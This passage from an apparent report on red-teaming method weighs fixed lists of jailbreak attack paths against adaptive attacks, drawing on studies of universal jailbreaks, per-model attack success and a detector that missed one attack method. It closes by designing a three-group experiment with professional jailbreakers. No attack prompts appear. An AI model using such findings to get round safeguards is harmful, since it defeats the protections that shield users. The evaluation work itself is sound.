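In 2026, AISI researchers reported that an automated, adaptive search found universal jailbreaks against commercial safeguards that had withstood long periods of human red teaming.

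These cases don't show how often adaptive attacks succeed in general. Researchers are more likely to publish a broken defence than a failed attempt to break one, and many of the defences were research proposals without the full protections of a commercial service. Timm and colleagues report that the strongest commercial safeguards have become much more robust after more than a year of repeated testing and improvement. But a developer who has tested a system only against fixed attacks has little reason to expect the same result against an attacker who adapts.

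### What testers gain from a fixed list

The strongest practical argument for listing attacks is that testers can repeat them. FAR.AI ran the same kinds of variant on Grok 4.3 and its successor, Grok 4.5. Ten of the expert's variants were universal for biology on Grok 4.3, and none were on Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, the number of universal variants stayed about the same or rose. If a new red team had attacked Grok 4.5 freely instead, readers could not have told whether the model had improved in biology or the team had paid less attention to biology.

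A list also lets readers see some gaps in the testing. Readers of FAR.AI's study can see that it did not test the models on multi-step tasks with tools, and readers of the OpenMRS tests can count the five that concern logging and decide that this is too few. With an open-ended search, readers can find such gaps only if the testers keep a careful log.

The third advantage is that a list makes testers try paths they would otherwise neglect. About two thirds of the vulnerabilities that the OpenMRS explorers found were injection flaws, in which a program treats a user's input as commands. This may be partly because OpenMRS had many such flaws, but people also tend to continue with whatever has just worked. FAR.AI's expert could also choose whether to use most techniques, and left out those that seemed unlikely to help. But to keep the test broad, the researchers required the expert to use all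 23 core strategies about equally.

That precaution makes sense because some techniques helped on one model or in one domain but not in another. An expert who drops a technique after it fails on Grok might miss a weakness in Gemini. A good average can also hide a complete failure. The detector in Guo and colleagues' study caught most withheld attacks but missed every one made with a particular method.

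These advantages depend on how testers use the list. If they spread their effort evenly over entries that are mostly hopeless, they will find less than an expert who goes straight to the promising ones. This happened on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, where the random selection found less than the expert did. The company's testers could give every entry its minimum effort but let experienced people choose the variants.

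### The missing direct comparison

None of these studies compares a sealed list of attack paths with independent red teams attacking the same AI system. In each case, something other than the method also changed, or the attackers had to stay within the list:

| Comparison | Attacks allowed | Effort | Testers | Adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written tests and exploration of OpenMRS | Different | Different | Partly the same | Only when exploring |
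| FAR.AI's random and expert selections | Same 67 techniques | 1,000 and 500 variants | A program and one expert | None |
| Original and later attacks on 12 defences | Different | Greater in the later attacks | Different | Mainly in the later attacks |

The invented company could run a better comparison. It would recruit professional jailbreakers, assign them by lot to three groups, and give each group the same saved version of the model and the same number of hours:

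- **Group A** follows the sealed list, using variants written in advance.
- **Group B** tries only the listed paths but may adapt its variants to the model's answers.
- **Group C** never sees the list and may try anything within the attacker limits.

If Group B found many more working paths than Group A, adaptation would be the likely reason. If Group C found working paths that were not on the list, the list would have an important gap. If Group B found working paths that Group C missed, the list would have drawn attention to something that free attackers neglect. The judges should not know which group produced an answer, and someone outside all three groups should decide which of Group C's paths the list already covered.

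Each group would need more than one team, because results can vary as widely as they did between the student teams in the STRIDE study. Five teams per group would give a fairer picture, but if each team spent 5,000 hours on all 125 paths, the 15 teams would need 75,000 hours. With a list of 20 paths and 10 hours for each, they would need 3,000 hours.

The choice of model also matters, because the company will learn little about the methods if the safeguards are so strong that every group fails, or so weak that every group succeeds within an hour. In July 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro would probably have been a better choice than Fable 5, because FAR.AI's expert had succeeded with about half of the variants on Gemini and none on Fable.
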